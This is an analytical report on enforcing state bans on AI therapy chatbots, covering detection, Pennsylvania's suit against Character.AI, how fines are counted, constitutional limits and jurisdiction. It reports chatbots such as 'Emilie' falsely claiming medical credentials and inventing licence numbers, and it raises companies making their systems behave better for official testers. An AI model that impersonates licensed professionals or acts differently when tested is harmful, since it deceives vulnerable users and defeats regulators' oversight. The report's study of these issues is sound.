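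The most obvious place to look for violations is the company's own servers. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) describes the objection of 42 attorneys general to the sale of Character.AI's chat histories and linked user profiles. They said the company held this data for more than 21 million US accounts. They also said the chats included personal thoughts users had shared with "therapist" and "physician" characters, and that the company had given risk scores to users it flagged. A regulator with the power to demand such records could learn far more from them than from complaints. But it would also be reading the private disclosures of the people it wants to protect, so a narrower request, perhaps for the characters' descriptions and a sample of anonymised chats, would be easier to defend.

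An agency may also decline to pursue a complaint because the law is unclear. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asked in the same Daily Herald article whether AI companies could comply by adding disclaimers to their websites, or whether any chatbot that describes itself as a therapist would be liable. An agency that doesn't know the answers may prefer to spend its investigators' time on cases it expects to win.

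### Inside clinics and hospitals

Forbidden AI use in a clinic leaves more traces than use at home. The software may appear in invoices and patients' records, and colleagues may see it on the screen. Patients may notice it too. In Illinois, a patient who discovers an AI recording she never agreed to can make a specific complaint against a named professional.

Patients can't detect some violations, though. If a chatbot writes a treatment plan and the therapist signs it unread, the plan looks like any other. If the therapist used a personal phone and account, the clinic's systems may have no record of it either.

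Staff use of AI tools that the employer has not approved, often called "shadow AI", overlaps only partly with lawbreaking, so its frequency is a poor measure of violations. A survey of shadow AI would count a therapist who uses a personal chatbot account to tidy up session notes. This may breach the clinic's rules, and possibly health privacy law, but the Illinois act allows the use of AI for keeping notes. The survey would miss a clinic that buys a chatbot and lets it counsel patients between appointments, because the clinic has approved the tool, even though it has probably broken the ban.

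The difference also affects who is likely to report the violation. An employer has good reason to look for staff who break its rules. When management chose the unlawful tool, the people best placed to notice are employees, who would have to report their own employer. Insurers could help catch these cases because they audit claims for their own reasons, and a clinic that bills a chatbot's conversation as an hour with a therapist is making a false claim.

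### The Pennsylvania case

Pennsylvania started looking for violations without waiting for a user to be injured. In February 2026 Governor Josh Shapiro announced a process for reporting bots that may be practising a profession without a licence, and residents can now use a form, hotline or email address. The Department of State, which licenses professionals, also set up a 12-member AI task force. According to the Shapiro Administration, it examines AI companions that may be practising without a licence and licensed professionals who may be misusing them.

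The Pennsylvania Department of State sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, on May 1, 2026, after an investigation. Its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator working in Harrisburg opened a free account with his government email address and searched the site for "psychiatry". The search returned many characters, and he chose one called "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April, though it is unclear how many violations that would make.

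The investigator told the chatbot that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and a full British registration in psychiatry. He then asked if it was licensed in Pennsylvania. It said yes and gave a licence number, PS306189, which is not valid for practising medicine in the state. The Shapiro Administration reported the day after it announced the suit that Shapiro had said in an interview that the chatbot was giving medical advice "within just a few minutes".

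Pennsylvania sued Character.AI under an old law, its Medical Practice Act, which makes it unlawful to practise medicine, or attempt to offer to practise it, without a licence. The medical board can ask a court to stop anyone who does so, and need not show that anyone was injured. The petition's single count alleges that the company practises medicine unlawfully by letting a character that claims to be a licensed doctor talk to the public. The state asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the conduct while the case continues. Hooper Lundy's *Pennsylvania Charges Character.AI with Unlicensed Practice of Medicine* (2026) calls the suit the first of its kind by state regulators against a chatbot developer. Texas and other states had already opened investigations into Character.AI over chatbots that pose as mental health professionals, according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing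 Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*.

Character Technologies declined to comment on the suit, but said its disclaimers tell users that characters are not real people and that everything they say "should be treated as fiction", Levy reported in *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI* (2026). The disclaimers also warn users not to rely on characters for professional advice. The law firm Dechert notes that a user created Emilie. By its summary, the company argues in part that people who know an interaction is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

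Reliance would matter more if an injured user were suing, but Pennsylvania only has to show that the company practised medicine or attempted to offer to do so. The company's better argument may be that a character in a role-play no more practises medicine than an actor in a hospital drama does, although an actor doesn't ask viewers about their symptoms and offer to assess them. The court would also have to decide whether the company is responsible for a character that one of its users invented. New York's Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that, according to Dechert, would prevent chatbot operators from escaping liability with a disclaimer that users are talking to a machine.

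News outlets had reported no ruling in the Pennsylvania case by early December 2026, seven months after the state filed it. On October 12, the company had entered Chapter 11, the US procedure for reorganising or selling an insolvent business under court supervision. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company cited high costs and potential liability from lawsuits and "regulatory engagement". Pennsylvania's suit was one of several pressures, and nobody outside the company can say how much it contributed to the bankruptcy.

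Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but a government can usually continue one that enforces its regulatory powers. Collecting money is harder, and if Pennsylvania had won a fine before October, it would probably have had to wait alongside the company's other creditors, on a list that already had more than 200 parties. Those creditors may receive some money. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reported that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and that Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8.

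The buyer plans to keep the platform running, so Emilie and characters like it could stay online after the company that Pennsylvania sued is gone. In an October notice to the bankruptcy court, the states had already asked that any buyer remove characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys. Bot Mutiny reports that the states tried and failed to agree terms with the company before it filed for bankruptcy.

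### Spotlight PA's test

A month after Pennsylvania announced its suit, reporters at Spotlight PA, a news organisation in the state, repeated the investigator's method on other sites (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI*). They used online articles and message boards to pick ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter chose a ready-made doctor character or, where necessary, wrote a description to create one, then listed hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number. Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

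Some of the five results are more damning than others. Talkie already had a character called "Dr. Jenna", with more than 37,000 "connectors", and this character suggested that the symptoms could come from depression. Replika's users have to create their own characters, and the reporter's character at first said it could not give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It produced a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. A regulator would have a much easier case against Talkie, particularly under a law like Nevada's, which covers a chatbot's false claims only if the company knowingly programmed them.

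The test is weak evidence about deterrence. Nobody ran it before the suit, so the number of sites that gave false licence numbers may have fallen from eight to five or risen from three. Ten sites are also too few to detect any but a very large change. Even if they had been a random sample, five out of ten would be consistent with a true rate from about 19% to 81%. The same chatbot can also answer differently on another day. Finally, only one company faced an injunction in the suit, under a medical licensing law, so we can infer little from the result about how other companies would respond to a flat fine.

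One well-publicised lawsuit did not lead the whole industry to fix an obvious problem within weeks. A false licence number is about the easiest violation to find and prevent, since a company can test for it and filter it out. The companies behind five popular sites either had not heard about the suit, had not got round to a fix, or did not think Pennsylvania would sue them next. The general-purpose chatbots did better, which suggests that the fix is feasible, though their makers may have had it in place long before the suit.

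The Pennsylvania case also does not show how likely a sanction is under the new AI laws, because the state did not sue under any of them. Estimating that probability for Illinois would require the department's counts of AI complaints, investigations, orders and payments. Even complete counts would cover only a short period, because in early December 2026 the Illinois act had been in force for 16 months, and the laws in Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont for less than six months.

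### Cheaper ways to find violations

Pennsylvania's investigator needed a free account and a few minutes, and software could repeat his conversation thousands of times. If a chatbot falsely claims to be licensed in one conversation out of ten, an investigator who tries it once will probably see nothing wrong, but 30 tries have a 96% chance of producing at least one false claim. Testing 100 apps 30 times each, at five minutes a conversation, would take one person about six weeks. Automated tests would take far less time and would leave a dated transcript of each violation that would help prove it.

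Researchers already test chatbots in a similar way. In a Stanford study described by the Daily Herald, they sent chatbots a message in which a user said they had just lost a job and asked about tall bridges in New York. Several chatbots listed bridges. The study looked for dangerous answers, but most of the new laws forbid an offer or a claim, which is easier to recognise in a transcript. In Illinois the offer itself is the violation, so a test conversation could support a case without any complaint.

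A test shows less about what ordinary users encounter the more an investigator has to coax the chatbot into calling itself a doctor. A dishonest company could also recognise official testers and show them a more careful product, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. Recognising an investigator is easy if they sign up with a government email address. Ordinary-looking accounts opened from inside the state would be harder to spot.

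A regulator could, even more cheaply, search app store listings every month for words such as "therapist" and "counselling" and write to the companies behind them. This would suit Colorado and Tennessee, where making such claims is itself the violation. It would miss companies that have rewritten their marketing. It would also miss the character Emilie, whose offending description was inside a platform with more than 18 million user-made characters and could be found only by searching the site itself.

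These methods raise the first of the four chances but may lower the second. If an agency has the staff to investigate 50 cases a year and notices 100, it investigates half. If automated testing doubles the number it notices to 200 and the staff stays the same, it investigates a quarter, and the probability of a sanction stays the same. The agency would still benefit, because it could choose the worst cases, and a case that arrives with a transcript should take less time. But a state that buys the software without hiring investigators should expect only a modest improvement. Publicity could add to that improvement, because a company that knows the state tests every therapy app each quarter will probably raise its estimate of the risk before the state has fined anyone.

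Incident reporting rules could require AI providers to tell the state about suicides, hospital admissions and other serious harm that they learn of. Character.AI reportedly gave risk scores to flagged users, which suggests that some providers could do this. But a company running an illegal service would be reporting itself, so the duty fits better in a state like Utah, which permits mental health chatbots under conditions, or in hospitals, which are used to reporting errors.

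Employees often know more than any tester, and a reward might persuade them to talk. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Such a scheme would work poorly with flat fines. At 30%, a single $10,000 fine would bring an engineer $3,000, and few people would give up their job for that. If the state counted 350 violations and collected on all of them, the reward would exceed $1 million, but the engineer would have to guess how the state would count. A fixed reward, paid after the state proves a violation, would avoid that problem. It would probably be most useful in clinics, where no outside tester can see a therapist sign a plan that a chatbot wrote.

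## What counts as one violation, and how large a fine can grow

Because the Illinois act does not define a violation, the licensing department could treat an AI therapy app as one continuing offence or count every message the app sends as a new offence. This choice affects the total fine far more than the difference between Illinois's $10,000 maximum and Nevada's $15,000 maximum.

### Units of violation

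Suppose the example app runs 20 advertisements a year, and each of its 5,000 users has 50 sessions in which the chatbot sends 20 messages.

| Unit | Violations in a year | Total at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | $10,000 |
| Advertisement | 20 | $200,000 |
| Day | 365 | $3.65 million |
| User | 5,000 | $50 million |
| Session | 250,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Message | 5 million | $50 billion |

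The app gains $420,000 a year by breaking the law, so counting violations by product or advertisement would not deter it even if the fine were certain. If the chance of a sanction is 12%, the state needs to count 350 violations for the expected fine to match that gain. Counting by day barely reaches that number, while counting by user exceeds it 14 times over. Raising the maximum fine per violation from $10,000 to $15,000 would increase each total by only half.

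The wording of the Illinois law could support several of these units. The ban covers advertising therapy as well as providing it, so an app that does both has arguably broken it twice. Offering therapy to the public sounds like a single act, however many people accept, but a company provides therapy to particular people at particular times, which suggests counting users or sessions.

The department also sets the amount of each fine, so it can count many violations and impose a small fine for each. A $100 fine for each of the app's 5,000 users would total $500,000, as much as 50 fines at the $10,000 maximum. The maximum keeps the total low only if the department counts few violations.

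In Nevada, the state has to sue, so a judge would decide what counts as one violation. The Nevada Legislature prohibited "any representation or statement" that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, which suggests that each statement is a separate violation. It separately prohibited making an AI therapist available "for use by a person in this State", which a judge could read as one violation per system or one per person.

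California has come closest to defining a single violation. *Assembly Bill No. 489* (California Legislature, 2025) applies the state's existing bans on false professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also prohibits any term implying that a licensed human is providing the AI's advice, and makes each use of a prohibited term a separate violation. On a literal reading, a chatbot that signs every message "Dr. Lee, MD" might commit two violations per message, one for "Dr." and one for "MD". But if 5,000 people read the words "licensed psychologist" on an app's home page, it is unclear whether the company has used the phrase once or 5,000 times.

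AB 489 also sets no fine of its own. Health licensing boards enforce it and can ask a court for an injunction. Other laws already make it a crime to practise without a certificate and let the state act against any unlawful business practice, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025). California could probably use its Unfair Competition Law to seek up to $2,500 per violation from a company that breaches AB 489. A judge would then have to decide whether to count violations in the same way.

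### The "Emilie" arithmetic

In the Pennsylvania case, the Department of State recorded about 45,500 user interactions with Character.AI's "Emilie". At $10,000 per violation, the penalty would be $10,000 if the whole product counted as one violation and about $455 million if each interaction did.

Many totals in between are possible. Counting each claim in the investigator's conversation separately (the profile, the title of doctor, the British registration, the Pennsylvania licence and its number) would give five violations and a $50,000 penalty. If "interactions" means messages and a typical user exchanged 20, there were about 2,275 users, and counting one violation per user would give a penalty of about $23 million.

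These totals are hypothetical. Pennsylvania asked for an injunction, not a fine, and the interactions took place on a platform with users around the world. Even if every interaction had been with an American, Pennsylvania's share, based on its roughly 4% of the US population, would be about 1,700 interactions, or $17 million in fines at the Illinois maximum. The state would also have to prove that each of those interactions broke the law, and it has described only the investigator's own.

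### The pelvic mesh judgment

California's courts have already had to count misleading medical claims under laws that do not define a violation. Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon sold synthetic mesh that surgeons implanted to treat incontinence and support sagging pelvic organs. California sued in 2016, alleging that the companies had hidden serious risks, including chronic pain and mesh wearing through the vaginal wall. After a trial without a jury, the judge found 153,351 violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of its False Advertising Law. The penalty was $1,250 for each of the 275,195 violations, or almost $344 million.

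The maximum was $2,500 per violation, a quarter of the maximum in Illinois. The total was so large because the judge counted each deceptive communication, including every brochure and every set of instructions packed with a device. The same communication could also count once under each law. Ethicon wanted the court to count days instead, or to base the number on how many women needed further surgery.

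In California Court of Appeal's *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the judges upheld the count for written material. They relied on three earlier cases that had tried to connect the number of violations to what the advertiser stood to gain:

- In *Olson* (1979), an estate agent had placed a misleading newspaper advertisement on eight occasions. Counting every copy of the *Los Angeles Times* could have produced a penalty of more than $2.5 billion under each law, which the court considered unconstitutional. It preferred to count one violation per publication, plus one for each person who read the advertisement or responded to it.
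- In *Morse* (1993), a lawyer had posted misleading letters to homeowners. The court counted every letter, because the lawyer had chosen the recipients and designed the letters to get their attention.
- In *JTH Tax* (2013), a tax preparation company had run misleading television and newspaper advertisements. The court accepted a count based on a percentage of their total audience.

The Court of Appeal thought Ethicon's material resembled the lawyer's letters more than the estate agent's advertisement, because the company had aimed it at particular doctors and at patients likely to want the product.

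A chatbot's reply is even more targeted, because the system writes it for one user. An app store listing is more like the newspaper advertisement, because anyone can read it. A court that followed the California cases might therefore count every deceptive reply as a violation, but count the listing's violations only by the number of people who read or responded to it. Courts elsewhere do not have to follow California, but they may find these cases useful, particularly in Maine and Vermont, where the AI therapy laws rely on consumer protection acts.

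The Court of Appeal cut the penalty by nearly $42 million, to $302,037,500, because the state had not proved what Ethicon's sales representatives said to doctors in their offices, over meals and at health fairs. The trial judge had inferred from the representatives' uniform training that these conversations were deceptive. The law professor Tushnet (2022), in *Cal. retains over $300 million in civil penalties against J&J on appeal*, called the appeal court's reasoning "deeply silly", since any given conversation with a trained representative was probably deceptive. She also noted that the ruling encourages companies not to keep records.

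A state that wanted to count Emilie's conversations would face the same problem. One false licence number does not prove that the character gave one to everybody, especially as chatbots vary their answers. The character's profile was presumably the same for every visitor, so the state could treat it like a printed brochure, but it would need transcripts to prove what the character said in each conversation. A chatbot company is much more likely to have transcripts than a sales representative is to have a recording of a lunch meeting, but the company could delete them quickly, and privacy would be a respectable reason to do so.

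Once a company's deception is proven, courts may accept a less precise count of the copies it distributed. The California Court of Appeal accepted an accountant's estimate of how many brochures Ethicon had distributed, although he had extrapolated from one salesperson's history. Ethicon had admitted that it could not work out the true number and had not suggested a better method.

A New Mexico jury used an even rougher count of violations in 2026, after finding that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, the jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. The state had wanted about $2 billion, based on 208,000 teenage users a month. Quartz reported that the jury found 37,500 violations of each of two provisions, and that one juror said the figure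 was based on an estimate of how many teenagers were affected. Another juror told The Durango Herald that the number was a compromise, but she thought each child was worth the maximum amount.

Meta's shares rose 5% in early after-hours trading. Investors may have been relieved that the jury had not accepted the state's count. The penalty equalled about 0.025% of the company's $1.5 trillion market value, so even a penalty for 75,000 violations may not deter a company of that size.

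### The constitutional limit

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a penalty is excessive if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash. He could lawfully carry the money, but he had committed a crime by not reporting it. The government wanted to keep all of it, although the federal sentencing guidelines recommended a fine of no more than $5,000 and the offence had caused little harm.

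*Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) established that the ban on excessive fines also applies to the states. Indiana had seized a $42,000 Land Rover from Tyson Timbs, who had pleaded guilty to a drug offence with a maximum fine of $10,000. The Supreme Court sent the case back to Indiana's courts without deciding whether the seizure was excessive. State AI fines must therefore satisfy the federal limit, but neither case set a dollar amount or a maximum number of violations.

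California's courts consider four factors: how culpable the defendant was, how the penalty compares with the harm, what similar laws impose, and whether the defendant can pay. In the mesh case, the only similar law the parties had mentioned was a federal one that caps certain medical device penalties at $1 million, which helped Ethicon. The other factors favoured the state. The trial judge had found permanent injuries to some patients and almost 20 years of deliberate concealment, and the reduced penalty was about 0.4% of Johnson & Johnson's $70.4 billion net worth.

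The judges also quoted a federal ruling against Dish Network, a satellite television company, which held that a company can't call an enormous total fine excessive just because it committed an enormous number of violations. That reasoning is more convincing when each violation is a distinct wrong, such as a call to a separate household, than when a regulator counts each of 20 messages in one conversation as a violation.

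A $455 million fine over Emilie would be hard to defend. It would be almost nine times the combined bids for Character.AI's platform and a licence to some of its intellectual property, which came to a little over $52 million. To justify a fine in the hundreds of millions, the state would probably need evidence that the character caused serious harm, not just proof of an unlawful offer.

The constitutional limit restrains fines on small companies more than on large ones, at least where courts consider ability to pay. A court might find $5 million excessive for a start-up but acceptable for a company worth $1 trillion. This partly addresses Bentham's complaint that fixed fines are unequal, since it protects poorer violators, but it does not make the fine large enough to affect richer ones.

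### Who an uncertain count deters

Suppose companies think there is a 90% chance the state will count the example app as one violation and a 10% chance it will count all 5,000 users. If the state sanctions a company that can pay any fine, the average penalty is about $5 million, nearly all of it from the less likely count. At a 12% chance of sanction, that company expects to lose about $600,000 a year. This is more than the $420,000 it would gain, so it obeys.

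A start-up with only $1 million to lose faces an average penalty of $109,000 if the state sanctions it. Its expected loss is about $13,000, which does not deter it. A founder who assumes the state will count only one violation puts the expected loss at $1,200.

The uncertainty can also drive out lawful products. Suppose a hospital group earns $30,000 a year in Illinois from a meditation app that is legal there. If it sees a 1% chance that the department will fine it by mistake, with the same uncertainty about the count, its expected loss is about $50,000, so it does better to withdraw the app. A start-up in the same position would expect to lose about $1,100 and would keep offering the app. The vague count therefore most affects companies with assets to lose and lawyers who plan for the worst, and these may be the companies states least need to worry about.

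Johnson & Johnson made a similar complaint when it asked the US Supreme Court to hear the mesh case. According to NAAG, the national association of state attorneys general, the company argued that the threat of massive penalties forces companies to settle and could discourage speech, investment and innovation. California replied that this was speculation. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023, so the penalty became final without a ruling on the argument.

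Settlements in other states suggest that the price of similar conduct can vary widely. Insurance Journal's *Judge Orders J&J to Pay $344 Million Over Vaginal Mesh Implants Marketing* (2020) reported that 41 states had settled similar claims for $117 million, an average of less than $3 million per state. California won about 100 times that average by going to trial. The state is much larger than most, but its size cannot explain the whole difference. A company would struggle to predict from these results what the next state will demand.

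The Illinois department could reduce the uncertainty by announcing how it will count violations before it brings its first large case. It might count each day a company offers unlawful therapy as one violation, and count by user only when a company knowingly deceives people. This would weaken the threat to a rich company that now fears the largest possible fine. But it would reassure the hospital group, and founders could no longer assume that their total fine for an app would be $10,000.

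### Other ways to set the size of a fine

New York's law on AI companions already sets penalties by the day. New York Legislature's *Section 1703* (2025) lets the attorney general seek up to $15,000 per day from an operator that violates the law, and sends the money to a suicide prevention fund. The operator's duties include having a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and reminding users that the companion is not human, according to The National Law Review's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* (2025).

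A full year of violations could cost an operator almost $5.5 million. If the example app faced this fine, a sanction probability of just under 8% would cancel its gain. The state would only need to establish when the violation began and ended, not examine thousands of conversations. A slow investigation would also increase the fine, which would partly offset the deterrence lost through delay. But a companion with 500 users would face the same daily maximum as one with 50 million. The wording also leaves room to argue whether two different breaches on the same day cost $15,000 or $30,000.

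New York sets some fines per violation rather than per day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on October 28, 2026 that prohibits chatbot operators from offering certain unsafe features to minors, with a fine of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). An earlier version of the bill would also have let the attorney general seek the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. Losing a model could cost a company far more than the fine, and the loss would grow with the model's value.

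The European Union ties its largest fines to turnover, a company's total annual revenue. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, the maximum for serious violations is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Act allows up to €35 million or 7% for prohibited uses of AI, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. For small companies, including start-ups, the maximum under the AI Act is the lower of the two figures.

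The table compares these maximums for two hypothetical companies, one with only the example app's $600,000 in revenue and the other with $10 billion.

| Method | $600,000 in revenue | $10 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One violation in Illinois | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| New York companion law, one breach lasting a year | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| AI Act, most breaches | $18,000 | $300 million |
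| GDPR, serious violations | €20 million | $400 million |

Under the AI Act, the small company's maximum fine for most breaches is less than the fines for two Illinois violations, while the large company's equals the fines for 30,000. Basing the maximum on turnover suits a large maker of general-purpose chatbots, for which therapy conversations may be a tiny part of the business. The number of violations also matters less, because the GDPR limits the total fine for linked breaches to the maximum for the most serious one. But turnover is a poor measure of harm. A conglomerate that sells mostly furniture would face a larger maximum than a specialist AI company that hurt many more people, and Becker would object to making the conglomerate pay more for the same harm. European regulators have some room to correct for this because they are supposed to keep fines proportionate.

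Fines can also rise when a company repeats an offence. New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* sets a maximum fine for developers of the largest AI models of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines cover failures such as not reporting a safety incident and do not concern therapy. A rising scale for therapy apps would let a state treat an honest first mistake leniently and still threaten a company that ignores a warning, but it would do little while enforcement is rare. If the chance of a sanction is 12% a year, only about 1.4% of violators would be sanctioned in both of the first two years, unless the first case led the state to watch them more closely. A founder could also close the company and start again as a first offender.

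A state can instead make the violator give up its profits, as Utah can. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1526* combines this remedy with a fine of up to $5,000 per violation. The introduced version of Iowa's *Senate File 2415*, a bill on mental health chatbots, proposed combining the same remedy with a fine of up to $40,000 per violation.

Taking a company's profits cannot deter it by itself unless the company is certain to be caught. If the state has a 12% chance of recovering the example app's $420,000, the company expects to lose about $50,000 and keep the rest. Adding the recovery to the Illinois fine would reduce the number of violations the state needs to count only from 350 to 308, so most of the deterrence would still have to come from the fine.

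All of these methods replace or supplement a maximum fine per violation. A state could also keep that maximum and limit the yearly total, as federal health privacy law does for repeated violations of the same rule. The largest possible yearly fine would then be easier to predict, but a large company might find it cheap.

### Whether $10,000 is enough

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois who studies AI in health care, said in September 2025 that the Illinois maximum fine of $10,000 "may not be enough to deter companies", especially compared with the penalties under the GDPR and the AI Act (IGPA, *Q&A with Sara Gerke on Illinois being first state to ban AI*). She still thought the law was having an effect, because some apps appeared to have already left Illinois.

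She compares a maximum for each violation with maximums that can cover a whole case. If Illinois counts one violation per product, she is clearly right about large companies, and probably about any app as profitable as the one in the example. If the department counts one per user, a popular app could face a larger fine in Illinois than in Europe. The companies that left may have feared a high count, or may have had little business in the state to lose.

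There is also a reasonable case for modest, predictable fines. A small company can pay a modest fine and is less likely to spend years fighting it. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016 and did not get a final judgment until 2023, after a nine-week trial and several appeals. Few licensing agencies could afford many cases like that. An agency that seeks smaller fines may be able to act against more companies, which would probably deter more than harsher penalties would, given the research that van Rooij and Fine describe. Predictable fines are also less likely to drive away lawful wellness apps.

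This argument depends on the state bringing more cases. The example app earns about $1,150 a day from breaking the law. Suppose the department sent the company a written warning and then fined it $1,500 for each day it continued. If the company thought it had an 80% chance of having to pay, it would expect to lose $1,200 a day in fines and should stop. The daily fine would be less than a sixth of the current maximum. But a company that knows a warning always comes first can keep whatever it earns before the warning arrives, so the state would still need a separate fine for that period.

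## Developers beyond the state's reach

These fines can deter a company only if the state can make it pay. But an AI provider may have no office, staff or bank account in the state, and its founders may live in another country. In the running example, the state collects 80% of the fines it imposes, so the sanction probability is 12% and the state must count 350 violations a year to deter the app. If it collected only 10%, the sanction probability would fall to 1.5% and the state would have to count 2,800 violations a year. At the Illinois maximum fine, 2,800 violations would cost $28 million, which few small companies could pay.

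### When a state has power over an app

A state court or agency cannot bind a company without personal jurisdiction, which means legal power over that particular defendant. A company is always subject to the courts of the state where it has its headquarters or is incorporated. In other states, the US Constitution requires that the company deliberately did business there and that the claim arises from or relates to that business. Agencies must meet this test too. The Supreme Court established it in *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945), a case that began when a state agency demanded unpaid contributions to an unemployment fund.

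In *Keeton v. Hustler* (1984), the US Supreme Court let New Hampshire's courts hear a libel claim against a national magazine that sold 10,000 to 15,000 copies a month there. The Vermont Supreme Court's *State of Vermont v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) extended that reasoning to Instagram. According to the state, more than 40,000 Vermont teenagers used the app each month, and Meta collected their data and sold advertising aimed at them to Vermont businesses. Meta objected that it offered the same app everywhere, but Hustler had also sold the same magazine nationwide. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Supreme Court declined in May 2026 to hear Meta's appeal. That leaves the Vermont ruling in place without endorsing it.

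Other courts have reached similar results. In January 2026, the Iowa Supreme Court rejected TikTok's argument that its users had created the connection to Iowa themselves by downloading the app, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok’s Iowa Contacts Let State Maintain Suit Over Kids’ Safety* (2026). Nevada's highest court agreed with TikTok that hundreds of thousands of downloads were not enough by themselves, but found that collecting residents' data and marketing to them was enough, according to the law firm Wilson Elser. The court applied the same reasoning in April 2026 in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Eighth Judicial District Court*. Foreign companies can also fall within the rule. A federal appeals court held that California's courts had power over Shopify, a Canadian payments company, because it took and commercially distributed the data of shoppers it knew were in California, as the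 National Law Review (2025) explained.

A therapy app that charges subscribers and stores their conversations probably does enough business in a state to meet this test. The example app has 5,000 paying users there. The Vermont judges also mentioned *be2 v. Ivanov*, in which a federal appeals court found that a dating site had too little connection with Illinois because the only evidence was that 20 people with Illinois addresses had created free profiles. A free therapy app with a few dozen local users and no advertising might also have too little connection with a state. A company that blocks users in Illinois could argue that it has chosen not to do business there, and it would no longer be offering them therapy.

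### From an order to a payment

Because an Illinois penalty order counts as a court judgment, the licensing department can use the ordinary methods of collecting a debt, such as seizing money in a bank account. Nevada has to win a lawsuit first. Neither state can seize property outside its own borders.

A company with no assets in the state may ignore the hearing and lose by default. If the state later tries to collect the fine elsewhere, the company can still argue that the state never had jurisdiction. It would lose that option if it appeared at the hearing and argued the point unsuccessfully, so a company with a good jurisdictional argument and no local assets has some reason to stay away.

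The Constitution requires each state to honour the court judgments of the others. If a user in Tennessee wins damages from a company in California, she can collect them in California. But courts have long made an exception for penalties. The leading case on the limits of that exception is *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892). A New York law made company directors personally liable for the company's debts if they signed a false statement about its capital. Huntington, a creditor, won a judgment against Attrill, a director, and tried to collect it in Maryland. Maryland's highest court refused because it considered the New York law penal.

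The US Supreme Court reversed that decision. It asked whether the law's purpose was to punish an offence against the public or to give an injured person a private remedy. The judgment against Attrill repaid a creditor, so Maryland had to honour it. An Illinois fine for AI therapy looks much more like a punishment, since the state collects it and need not show that anyone was injured. *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance* (1888) is a closer precedent, because there the Supreme Court refused to help Wisconsin collect penalties from a Louisiana insurer that had not filed required reports.

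The exception may not cover these fines. In 1935 the Supreme Court required states to honour each other's tax judgments, and Illinois could argue that a regulator's civil penalty is closer to a tax debt than to a criminal fine. Even if the exception does apply, another state's courts may choose to enforce the fine. But the department would have to hire lawyers in that state and argue a point of constitutional law, which makes little sense for one $10,000 fine.

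Courts in other countries generally won't collect foreign penalties either. Huntington also pursued Attrill in Ontario. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, applied much the same test and let him collect. A judge in London or Toronto would therefore probably enforce an injured user's damages more readily than Illinois's fine.

The state may find it easier to collect money that has not yet reached the developer. Apple and Google collect subscription payments for many apps and pass on the developer's share later. A court with power over the app store could perhaps order the store to pay the state out of what it owes the developer. This would work only while the app is still earning money through the store.

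### Four kinds of developer

The table shows an invented probability that each kind of developer pays a fine once the state has imposed it. The earlier steps are unchanged, so the state still imposes a fine for 15% of violations.

| Developer | Chance of payment | Sanction probability | Violations the state must count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US firm | 95% | 14% | 295 |
| Small US start-up | 50% | 7.5% | 560 |
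| Foreign developer with no US assets | 10% | 1.5% | 2,800 |
| Anonymous app | 1% | 0.15% | 28,000 |

A large US firm has property and customers across the country and can't easily ignore a judgment, so it will usually contest the law or the number of violations instead. States are also willing to sue such firms. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that it deceptively marketed ChatGPT as safe, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*.

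A start-up is easy to find, but it may have closed or spent its money by the time the state wins its case. A foreign developer may be well known and able to pay the fine but still pay nothing, though it would have to worry about the judgment if it wanted American investors or a US office.

If an app's developer is anonymous, the state may not know whom to notify of the hearing. If a regulator gets the app removed, the developer can upload it again under another name without paying the fine. The app would lose its reviews and perhaps its users' conversation histories, which probably matter more to a therapy app than to most software.

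This ordering is awkward for the states, because users of the apps that obey may move to ones that no regulator can reach.

### What happened with online pharmacies

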